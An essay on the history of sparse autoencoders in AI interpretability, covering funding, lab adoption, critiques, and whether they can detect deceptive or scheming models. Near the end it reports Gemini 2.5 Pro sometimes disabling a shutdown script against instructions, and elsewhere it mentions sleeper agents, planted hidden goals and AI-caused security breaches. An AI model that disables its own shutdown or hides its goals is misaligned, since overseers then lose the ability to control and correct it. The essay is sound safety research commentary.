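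Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, along with measuring risks, improving human feedback and making AI truthful. Applicants had to explain how their project's success would help prevent certain failures, such as a model deceiving its evaluators, or reduce the risk of power-seeking AI depriving humanity of its influence over the future. Open Philanthropy expected most of each proposal to describe the project itself, but said it would examine these explanations critically.

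Applicants therefore had to make a safety argument to get funding. This requirement is better evidence of the funder's motives than of the applicants', because someone who was simply curious about neural networks had the same incentive to describe the work in terms of safety.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports grants of $14,459,002 across all research directions and names 24 recipients. Six of them, including David Bau of Northeastern University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, were probably funded for interpretability. An equal split would have given those six about $3.6 million in total. Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 for Bau's research on interpreting language models. The 2022 grants supported interpretability in general and can't have been a response to SAE results, because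 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published their interim report eight months later.

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano welcomed Olah's section. His simplest argument was that interpretability could give a clear early warning. People who understood how a model was thinking could notice that it behaved well only because someone was watching. They might still fail to fix the problem, but it would not take them by surprise. He was less sure about training models not to appear to have dangerous thoughts, because training might teach them to hide those thoughts instead.

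Christiano wanted researchers to understand tiny parts of networks very well before turning to large models. He admired an experiment on neurons that detect curves in images. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written algorithm recovered half of that drop. He thought a good explanation should recover all of it, and suggested that newcomers attempt this as a first project. He also feared that people would move to larger models too soon, because the easiest parts of a model become easier to understand as it grows while the hardest parts become harder.

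SAE research took a different course. Anthropic went from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet in less than eight months.

### Who paid for an early SAE paper

The acknowledgements in the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest evidence linking safety funding to SAEs. Of the five authors, Logan Riggs had support from the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, and Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Hoagy Cunningham acknowledged help from MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors.

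Huben was not among the 24 named recipients from the 2021 call, so the grant probably came from elsewhere. OpenAI also gave the team credits for the models that labelled its latents, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing power through EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

These acknowledgements show that safety organisations supported some of the people who developed SAEs, but not that the funders asked for SAEs or that the researchers would have chosen another method without the money. The paper's conclusion does document one motive, presenting the work as a possible step towards enumerative safety.

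### The laboratories turn to SAEs

In October 2023, Anthropic announced its results on the one-layer model. Although the evidence came from a single layer of 512 neurons, Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science". This was encouraging for anyone deciding whether to fund the field or work in it, because engineering problems tend to yield to more computers and more people.

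In the announcement, Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability one of its longest-term bets on AI safety. It also hoped that monitoring and steering models from the inside would make them reliable enough for businesses and society to adopt, so it had a commercial motive as well as a safety one.

By January 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had grown and was planning its next projects around its recent SAE results. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the team had trained SAEs on an eight-layer model and then on models with billions of parameters. The safety case influenced what the researchers looked for as well as how they described it. In the eight-layer model, they gave priority to latents that might matter for safety and found some for violence, spam and conflicts between people, along with many for a single word or punctuation mark in emotional text.

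The same update also describes scientific problems that more engineering would not obviously solve. Before moving to language models, the team had looked for features in very small networks that classify handwritten digits, expecting this to be easier. It found readable latents for different ways of drawing each digit, but could not tell whether these were features of the network or just groups of similar images. An accurate reconstruction needed either about as many latents as images or many latents active at once. Anthropic acknowledged that its newer work also produced interpretable latents without clear evidence that they were the true features, or all of them.

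The "engineering rather than science" claim was therefore only partly right as a prediction. By May 2024, engineering had produced millions of latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, many of them readable, but making a complete list still required knowing what should be on it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team committed even more explicitly to SAEs. In a 2024 progress update, the team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The introduction includes no safety reason for either goal. The team said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format, and several of the experiments tested Anthropic's ideas.

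"Ghost grads" is an addition to the training loss meant to revive dead latents. Anthropic had reported that it worked significantly better than its earlier method, but the DeepMind team found that it worked less well. Multiplying the extra term by the share of latents that were dead made it competitive again. Such exchanges gave laboratories a reason to work on the same method, since they could test and improve each other's results.

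In 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which let outside researchers study SAEs without training their own. In March 2025, after disappointing results on detecting harmful intent, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research.

OpenAI contributed the GPT-4 dictionary in 2024 and the study of persona latents in 2025. Training data gives a rough idea of how much larger the companies' efforts had become. Cunningham's team trained each SAE on at most 50 million activation vectors, while OpenAI trained its largest SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens, about 800 times as many. This was spending on SAEs specifically, though probably small compared with the cost of training GPT-4.

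### Investors and the wider case for interpretability

Goodfire, a company founded in 2024 to develop interpretability tools, raised much more money than the early grants had provided, mainly by promising useful products. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described tools that would help developers debug AI models.

Goodfire's next funding round raised $50 million, with Anthropic among the investors. A notice from the law firm Pillsbury (2025) dates the round to April 2025. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, and connected this with the responsible development of powerful AI. The announcement is mainly about Ember, a platform meant to let customers inspect and change what happens inside a model. It mentions SAEs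 only once, in a list of the team's past achievements.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* explains the company's plans without mentioning SAEs. It describes using interpretability to design models more deliberately and to discover what scientific models have learned. Its examples are a language model that hallucinated half as often after training and a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. The company says that alignment is part of its mission, but investors did not need to believe in enumerative safety to see commercial value in these uses.

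Goodfire's three rounds add up to $207 million, about 14 times what Open Philanthropy awarded across all four directions in April 2022. Most of this money arrived after researchers had begun reporting that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Goodfire's growth is therefore good evidence of enthusiasm for interpretability, but only weakly suggests enthusiasm for SAEs in particular.

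OpenAI's interest in Goodfire was similar. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The timing suggests a practical safety motive. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who disputes the view of neurons that made SAEs seem necessary.

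The best-known appeal for more interpretability research is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's change of course. It describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding a model's tendencies to deceive people or seek power and its weaknesses to jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei himself expected a sophisticated and reliable tool of this kind within five to ten years.

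SAEs are an important part of the essay's history of the field, but Amodei based much of his optimism on newer work that traced circuits of connected features. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure appears to include the dead latents in the largest dictionary, which had only about 12 million working latents. He acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them.

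Amodei acknowledged a gap between finding features and using them to reduce risk, and he thought it would remain even if researchers knew every concept and circuit. He cited the blind auditing game as evidence that the gap was narrowing.

He was also open about Anthropic's commercial interest. The company planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, and he told competitors to invest too if they wanted to prevent this. In the 2025 essay, he also argued for restricting chip exports to China, because a longer American lead would allow more time to develop interpretability.

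### Safety funders become more demanding

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy launched a much larger call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), and planned to spend about $40 million in five months on technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Seven of these areas came under "model transparency". Open Philanthropy marked only one of the seven as a favourite, the use of a model's internals for realistic tasks, and noted that interpretability had rarely outperformed methods that treat a model as a black box.

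Another of the seven areas was finding feature representations. Open Philanthropy called SAEs and related methods a significant breakthrough and the most widely studied approach, but it wanted to fund alternatives. Proposals had to identify which weakness of sparse dictionary learning they would address. Suggested projects included looking for features that SAEs miss because the features are rarely inactive or don't correspond to a single direction. Careful modifications of SAEs were eligible, but Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund proposals that differed more from existing methods.

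SAEs were also a possible tool in other areas. One suggestion was to train probes on SAE latents and test whether the probes generalised better. Applicants would have to compare any such probe with strong alternatives, such as training the model itself as a classifier.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrated on deception. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The organisation wanted methods to detect when a model's statements contradicted what it internally represented as true, and methods to steer models away from such behaviour. These methods had to outperform alternatives that don't need access to a model's weights.

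The call described supervised probing as the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour. It excluded research on new training objectives for SAEs unless researchers also tested how well the SAEs worked for monitoring or steering. It welcomed negative results showing that ordinary training consistently steers models better than methods inspired by interpretability.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a competition in which some teams would create deceptive models and others would try to expose them without knowing in advance what they were looking for. That task is closer to the problem Olah described in 2021 than testing whether a latent's label matches some text is.

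Safety was still the reason for funding interpretability in both calls, but neither funder treated a better dictionary as progress in itself. The funders who cared most about safety were among the first to ask for something else, which would be surprising if the safety framing had been only a way to promote SAEs.

### Why SAEs in particular?

The safety case explains why interpretability was funded better than it explains why SAEs became popular. Christiano's comments describe growing agreement in 2021 that interpretability was important, and Open Philanthropy was already funding it on safety grounds in 2022. But SAEs became popular only after September and October 2023, when two groups used them to extract readable latents from language models. The main change was that researchers now had a method that seemed to work.

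Enumerative safety gave people a more specific reason to choose SAEs, because a guarantee based on a complete list needs a method that produces lists. Linear probes can also serve safety, but they don't produce lists. This probably mattered to some researchers, including Cunningham's team. But a researcher who only wanted to untangle polysemantic neurons would also have had good reason to try SAEs.

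SAEs also took little computing power to train. At the speed of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs, a student with one graphics processor could train about 50 in a weekend. The models and training text were public, and the team published its code. After Gemma Scope, many projects did not need to train an SAE at all. Amodei encouraged academics and independent researchers to join the field, saying that much of the work doesn't require huge computing resources.

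SAEs are also convenient for publishing because they are cheap to train and have many adjustable parts. Researchers can change the activation function or the penalty, train a new SAE, and report a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. They don't have to show that the improvement helps anyone detect deception, which would take longer and might not succeed. Funders seem to have noticed this. Open Philanthropy discouraged projects that would mainly "hill-climb" existing scores, and Schmidt Sciences excluded untested improvements to SAE objectives. These rules suggest that the funders expected many such proposals, but it is only an inference that quick results attracted people to SAEs.

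Mentoring probably spread the method further. A newcomer with a few months for a project needs a problem small enough to finish and a mentor who understands it, and by 2024 SAE research had plenty of both. The training programmes were not created to promote SAEs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was recruiting for a mechanistic interpretability programme in October 2022, before the first SAE report, and its announcement cited Christiano's comments on the 2021 call. The safety case had helped to create a group of people looking for interpretability projects, which SAEs then provided.

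Anthropic encouraged outsiders more directly by publishing lists of open problems. It also welcomed the spread of its enthusiasm for dictionary learning, and cited another group's study applying SAEs to attention layers. Prestige may have helped attract new researchers, who could work on the same questions as a leading company and hope it would notice.

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the model brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. The public could use it for only 24 hours, but Anthropic later used it to explain interpretability to business customers, and Amodei called it the most memorable use of the technique. The demonstration had almost nothing to do with deception or auditing, but it showed in a few seconds that a latent could control a model's behaviour, which is easier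 to appreciate than a table of reconstruction errors. Press comparisons with brain scans had a similar appeal, though there is no good measure of how many researchers or funders they influenced.

The 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies, enough to show that SAEs had become a substantial field, but a count of papers can't show why people wrote them. A paper may mention safety in its introduction because safety was the main motive for the work, because a funder required it or because papers in the field usually do. Better evidence would come from asking researchers what else they had considered working on, or from comparing successful grant applications with rejected ones.

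The funders and Anthropic cited safety when they committed the money, so the safety framing was probably a major cause of the early non-profit funding and of Anthropic's long-term investment. DeepMind's stated goals for choosing SAEs in 2024 were technical, and Anthropic's example is at least as plausible an explanation for that choice as the safety framing. Low costs and available mentors may have mattered more to the many smaller projects that followed than any argument about guarantees. These causes also reinforced one another, because safety money supported people who made SAEs easier to use, and the resulting papers made the method look like a more promising investment to the next funder.

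## Whether the hopes were reasonable on the evidence then available

Researchers and funders chose SAEs before anyone had properly compared them with simpler methods, so the disappointing results of 2025 can't show that they chose badly. Whether they were reasonable depends on the evidence they had and what they were deciding. Funding research that will probably fail can be reasonable, since a project with a 5% chance of success is worth paying for if success would be worth more than 20 times its cost. Expecting success is reasonable only if the evidence makes it likely. Anyone telling others that the work will help with safety should also accurately convey how strong the evidence is, because people who overestimate it may drop precautions they still need.

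### Late 2022: artificial data

By the end of 2022, the only clear success with SAEs had been on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated superposition in tiny networks, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had drawn no firm conclusion from the one language model they tested. It was conjecture that large models also store features in superposition, that an SAE could find them all, and that people could then tell from the list whether a model was dangerous.

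Nobody had compared SAEs with linear probes, but the comparison would have meant little without an SAE that worked on a language model. Harder artificial data would have made a better test that was still easy to run. Sharkey's team had used only twice as many features as dimensions, and could have raised that ratio in 2022 without using a language model. Nobody could have known the result then, but when Korznikov and colleagues raised the ratio in 2026, most of their SAE designs missed nearly all the true features.

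Some researchers already had doubts about interpretability in general. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors published a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they had avoided a broad call for interpretability and focused on specific transparency problems that were more tractable and neglected.

Nobody had grounds to expect a complete list of features for a large model. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have such grounds, and they warned readers in a footnote against the simplest version of the safety argument. Paying a few people to try SAEs was still reasonable, since the work cost little and no rival method seemed likely to produce a list of features.

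### October 2023: readable latents in small models

By October 2023, Cunningham's team and Bricken's team had both extracted readable latents from real language models. They had shown that latents were easier to label than neurons and that some influenced a model's output. But the models were small, and the reconstructions lost much of the information the models used to make predictions.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues agreed that the field had not yet produced anything useful outside interpretability itself. The SAE results had made Greenblatt more optimistic, and he called the field "a reasonable bet to put some resources in", but he knew of no plausible account of how it would solve central problems such as auditing for deception. Nanda thought models clearly had structure that people could understand, but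 he was fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would require explaining something like 99.9% of a model.

Greenblatt's rough calculation shows why the standard had to be so high. GPT-3.5 achieves about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a simple model that predicts text from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. An explanation that captured less than 98% of that improvement might therefore cover only what a weaker and safer model could do, and miss everything worrying about GPT-4. Nanda found this compelling, though he suspected that the safety-relevant differences lay in a few crucial places rather than in a small improvement everywhere.

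Greenblatt also doubted that even very successful interpretability would reduce the odds of hidden scheming by more than a factor of ten. If the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand, a tenfold reduction in the odds would leave it at about 2.4%. He thought finding evidence of deception could be much easier than ruling deception out.

In the same conversation, another participant, Oliver Habryka, suggested the missing test, which was to ask a model an innocuous question and check whether its neurons for murder and deception became active. Greenblatt replied that training a linear probe for them would be more effective. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first. He would have trusted an SAE latent somewhat more than a probe, but he expected deception to be split across many subtler features.

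Neither SAE paper had tested its latents as detectors against a linear probe. A first comparison would have been quick, since SAEs for small models took little time to train and probes take even less. Researchers could have trained both to recognise French or computer code, then tested them on text from an unfamiliar source. A poor result for the SAEs would not have been conclusive, because advocates could reasonably have blamed immature SAEs and small models. But it would have shown that their supposed advantage over probes needed evidence.

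Researchers did run other quick tests. In the comments on the debate, Sam Marks described training SAEs on Pythia-70M after randomising its weights. Most of the latents had no obvious pattern and were active on more than 10% of tokens, and the best ones only recognised particular words. This was a reasonable sign that SAEs on the trained model had found something the model had learned, although Heap and colleagues later reported that standard label scores differ little between trained and random models.

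Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, explained why a readable latent might not correspond to anything the model uses. He imagined a model that draws animals. Its first half converts the user's request into 50 numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length. Its second half draws from those numbers without using the concept of a giraffe. An SAE trained on the second half would probably still find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each drawing shows only one animal, which makes the animals sparse. Someone who read these latents would misunderstand how the model draws. The blogger nostalgebraist replied that a language model performs a huge number of tasks, usually about one at a time, so a dictionary with limited space might separate the tasks and still keep the real variables within each one. Nobody had evidence to settle the disagreement.

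The evidence therefore supported funding more strongly than in 2022, but it still gave little reason to expect a safety guarantee. Anthropic's statement that the next main obstacle seemed to be "engineering rather than science" went beyond what results from a one-layer model could support. Greenblatt and Nanda's doubts show that people could see this at the time.

### May 2024: a commercial model

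*Scaling Monosemanticity* showed that SAEs could extract readable, often abstract latents from a large commercial model, and that raising some of them changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. The ideas that the latents could detect deception and that a dictionary could be nearly complete were still conjecture.

By this date it was harder to excuse the lack of a comparison with probes. Anthropic's researchers had already trained a linear classifier on SAE latents to find the latent for unsafe code. Training the same classifier on Sonnet's ordinary activations, and comparing the two on new programs, would have taken very little compute compared with training the SAEs. Another group at Anthropic had reported a month earlier that simple linear probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Probes were therefore a serious alternative to SAEs for the task that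 interested safety researchers.

The Google DeepMind team later regretted its choices in this period. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recall taking up SAEs as a possible route to an interpretable description of any activation. They felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether this would work. They had measured progress by the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. They made this judgment in hindsight, but a practical test had been available from the start, and people had suggested it.

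### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before the Sonnet paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. A prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, lists them with his probabilities. He judged the outcomes in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper came out.

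| The paper would … | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| have people inspect what activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| change behaviour by raising or lowering hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
| show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
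| find and remove a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| find and fix a new fault that was not represented in that data | 5% | No |
| use reconstruction error to flag anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| make a model more robust by training it against disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| make arbitrary edits that nobody had chosen by looking at the latents | 5% | No |

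Casper expected the first three because interpretability papers had done such things before. He thought most of the others could show that SAEs were competitive with other techniques. For example, he would have been very impressed if Anthropic had used an SAE to find and fix a sleeper agent without training the SAE on examples of the agent's defection.

Casper had assigned a probability p to each of ten things the paper might do. He added 1 − p points for each one it did and subtracted p points for each one it did not. The three successes added 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 points, and the seven failures subtracted 1.00 in total, so the paper scored −0.74. Casper concluded that it had underperformed his expectations.

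The score is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the number of things the paper did (three) minus the average number implied by Casper's probabilities (3.74). If the ten events were independent, those probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen. The events were probably related, which would make seven failures together even more likely. The paper did roughly what a well-informed sceptic should have expected. It is more telling that Casper, who followed the field closely, thought before seeing the paper that Anthropic probably would not show SAEs beating another method at anything useful.

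Traders in the market bet on whether anyone would accomplish at least eight of the ten by late May 2025, using a model about as good as Sonnet, and at one point they put the chance at 16%. But later in 2024 Casper thought that mechanistic interpretability might be on the verge of practical use. Traders in another market put the chance that SAEs or a similar method would beat other approaches on a practical task within about a year at 63%, which he considered surprisingly low. So shortly before the negative results of 2025, even a prominent critic thought some practical success was likely.

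### The charge of safety washing

Casper praised the paper's experiments but was also "beginning to be concerned" that safety washing explained Anthropic's recent approach better than practical safety work did. Safety washing means presenting work as safety research mainly to improve an organisation's image. He complained that the company relied on hand-picked examples, made sweeping claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", did not submit its papers to peer review, and promoted each result heavily.

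Casper thought this promotion had already done harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem of AI models. Cody Rushing replied that it was unfair to blame Anthropic, whose researchers had clearly said that much remained to be done. Nanda agreed and accused the firm of lying. Another reader pointed out that the same claim had appeared in a letter to President Biden, and that John Carmack, who signed the letter, and Martin Casado had since admitted the claim was false. Casper accepted that these replies were basically fair, but still thought that Anthropic's broad claims helped create such misconceptions. He cited the firm's claim on the day the Sonnet paper appeared, so the firm must have been responding to earlier work.

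In another reply, Zack Davis asked whether steering was already a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had looked at the latents first, then chosen edits that the latents made easy. A fair test would start with a fixed set of edits and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. Aaron Scher suggested testing whether weakening the sycophancy latents improved a model's score on a standard sycophancy benchmark. He also noticed that some passages closely related to AI risk only weakly activated the latent for that subject. A monitor might then have to treat any activation as a warning, which would make false alarms more likely.

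Chris Leong thought Casper's criticism was too strong, because outsiders could run many of the missing tests but only a company with a large model could show that the method scaled. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing the robustness of its methods. Ten months later, Anthropic published the blind auditing game. The game did not show that SAEs beat simpler methods, but a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to run such a demanding test.

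The evidence supports a complaint about Anthropic's communication better than one about its motives. *Scaling Monosemanticity* states that it does not show any features to be useful for safety, an unlikely admission if the aim was safety washing. But Anthropic could foresee that many more people would read its announcements and the press coverage than the paper. Rushing quoted Chris Olah's remark to the New York Times that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Experts probably understood this as a comment about superposition and scale, but other readers could easily take it as a comment about dangerous AI. Two months later, in an Anthropic update, Olah wrote a note for other researchers titled "The Next Five Hurdles".

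Greenblatt thought the work was useful but systematically overrated, and said Anthropic could do more to prevent people from overrating it. He thought it would be a bad sign if people overrated a field whose main purposes include testing for subtle and dangerous failures.

### Segerie's second look

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that listing a model's features was probably infeasible and would not reveal danger anyway. Around the end of 2024 he reviewed the essay claim by claim, gave his confidence in each, and admitted that he had been too confident that listing features was infeasible. The idea behind SAEs already existed when he wrote the essay, but friends of his had tried it without success, and he was surprised by how well it later worked. He now thought that enumerative safety might be the end goal of interpretability.

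He still could not see how to make the argument from SAEs. A dictionary that explained only 65% of the variance would reproduce a much worse model. The most capable models were the ones that mattered, but Anthropic had studied Sonnet instead of its larger model, Opus, which he attributed to computing cost. Some features might span several layers or be beyond human understanding.

Segerie changed his view of auditing for deception only slightly. He had called it "out of reach" with interpretability, which he now considered a little too strong, and said instead that it was much simpler without interpretability. He noted that the first major findings of deceptive behaviour had come from prompting models and studying what they did. He did not count finding a sycophancy latent as an audit. He also couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic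 task. A possible exception was the company Sieve's report that SAEs controlled a model's output more precisely than prompting or fine-tuning when prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens. Segerie found this interesting but thought it might be a toy example.

His review suggests that the hopes were reasonable grounds for funding the research, but not for claims about safety. He changed his mind about feasibility after seeing the progress, which is good evidence that the research produced something unexpected, as funders of speculative work hope it will. But he still had no argument that a dictionary of features could guarantee safety.

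### The size of the bet

Advocates could say in their defence that they had been open about their chances of success, as Olah was in *Interpretability Dreams*. SAE research in 2022 and 2023 was also small in scale and cheap, and a reliable way to find hidden goals would have been extremely valuable. The method then scaled to a commercial model faster than sceptics had expected. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds that science often produces tools nobody foresaw. It argues that even a weak version of this argument justifies some fundamental research, but does not claim that interpretability matters more than other safety work.

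That last qualification matters because the effort grew, and a speculative method can merit the work of ten researchers without meriting that of a large share of new researchers. Ruby, who helps run the forum LessWrong, described mechanistic interpretability in May 2024 as one of the most accessible and popular technical routes into AI safety. In the 2023 debate, Nanda talked about finding projects for his "new army" of scholars from the MATS training programme. Segerie had complained in 2023 that too many junior researchers chose the field, but by the time of his review he was pleased that MATS and other programmes had broadened what they offered. Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers worked on SAEs, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

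Early tests become more valuable as a field grows. Suppose 100 people are working on SAEs, and five of them could compare SAEs with probes in three months, using 15 person-months of work. If the result had a 50% chance of leading a third of the field to change direction a year earlier, the test would redirect about 200 person-months of work on average. In a field of five people, the same test would redirect only about 10 person-months, less than it took to run. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of them.

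The most reasonable criticism is about timing and scale. Starting the research was a good bet in 2022, and expanding it after October 2023 was defensible. Expanding it through 2024 without asking whether SAE latents beat a probe was a mistake, and it was avoidable on the evidence then available. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by DeepMind's team, takes a similar view, describing SAEs as useful but not enough to justify the field's level of investment.

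### A longer record of disappointment

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that trying to explain neural networks from their smallest parts is probably a mistake. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and that people often can't explain why they chose a parking space. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, the model would probably have been needlessly large. A short explanation would also omit unusual cases, where many risks arise.

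Critics place SAEs last in a series of interpretability methods that looked promising at first. From 2015, researchers made images showing what activated individual neurons, but neurons often responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to affect a model's output, but a 2020 study found that some of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In a 2023 study, researchers spent months finding the parts of DeepMind's Chinchilla model involved in one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

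Everything in this record except the SAE results was public by October 2023. It should have made people more cautious about attractive examples, and it suggested specific checks, such as testing the method on models with random weights and on new datasets. SAE researchers used some of these checks, including the one with random weights. The record doesn't show that funding was unreasonable, because a run of failures is normal before a difficult method works, as it was for neural networks.

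The compression argument also sets a higher standard than safety requires. An auditor needs an accurate answer to a question such as why a model deleted a file, not a paragraph that explains the entire model. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which was too strong even in May 2025, since SAEs had already helped auditors find a planted goal under favourable conditions. They recommend representation engineering, a method of finding meaning in patterns across many neurons and using those patterns to control models. This is a sensible alternative, though Hendrycks helped develop it and so was not a neutral judge.

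A few months later, Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) but conceded the point about safety. He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part. He listed cases in which analysis had improved models, but he had no safety success to cite. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the change from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without identifying any circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, but also invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working. He advised the field to diversify away from AI safety.

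### Interpretability judged by results

By then Nanda had also lowered his ambitions for the field. Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises the change as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues developed this view into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress with today's models, and then try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. They also recommend that exploration without such a task normally last no more than a few weeks before someone checks whether it has produced anything useful.

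Their own work on shutdown shows how this can save effort. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro mathematics problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. An SAE might have revealed latents for survival or disobedience and made self-preservation look like a more convincing explanation.

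Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have struggled even more if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. David Bau, whose research on language models Open Philanthropy had funded, also responded to Nanda's post, using the story of Venetian glassmaking at a workshop (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025).

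The pursuit of practical results may also displace work on understanding, even when researchers want both. Work on a model's internals usually takes more effort than prompting, but the pragmatic standard requires it to outperform prompting. A project that explains how a model represents something without improving any safety measure may then look like a failure. NLAs show how far usefulness and understanding can diverge. Their written descriptions have helped auditors, but the model that writes them is itself a black box, so nobody can trace a particular statement to a particular part of an activation.

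In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI, the lead author of the GPT-4 dictionary paper, argues for keeping the original aim. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing at a fault from a program's output. He expects methods that people understand to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before they fail. He also argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see how much its performance suffers. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests.

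Gao gives an example of progress that does not depend on a safety task. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. One reader replied that no person could keep all the detail of an advanced model in mind, and that a more modest version of Gao's aim would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

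The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda's team says that some of the field should pursue basic science, and that its own members disagree about how much. Its advice is for the next researcher choosing what to work on, who the team thinks is already too drawn to elegant problems. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both essays, argues that each gets something important right and misses something.

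The history of SAEs gives some support to each side. If researchers had insisted on practical tests in 2023, they would probably have learned sooner that latents make poor detectors. But they might also have abandoned SAEs before anyone used them to explain why training GPT-4o on bad medical advice could make it malicious.
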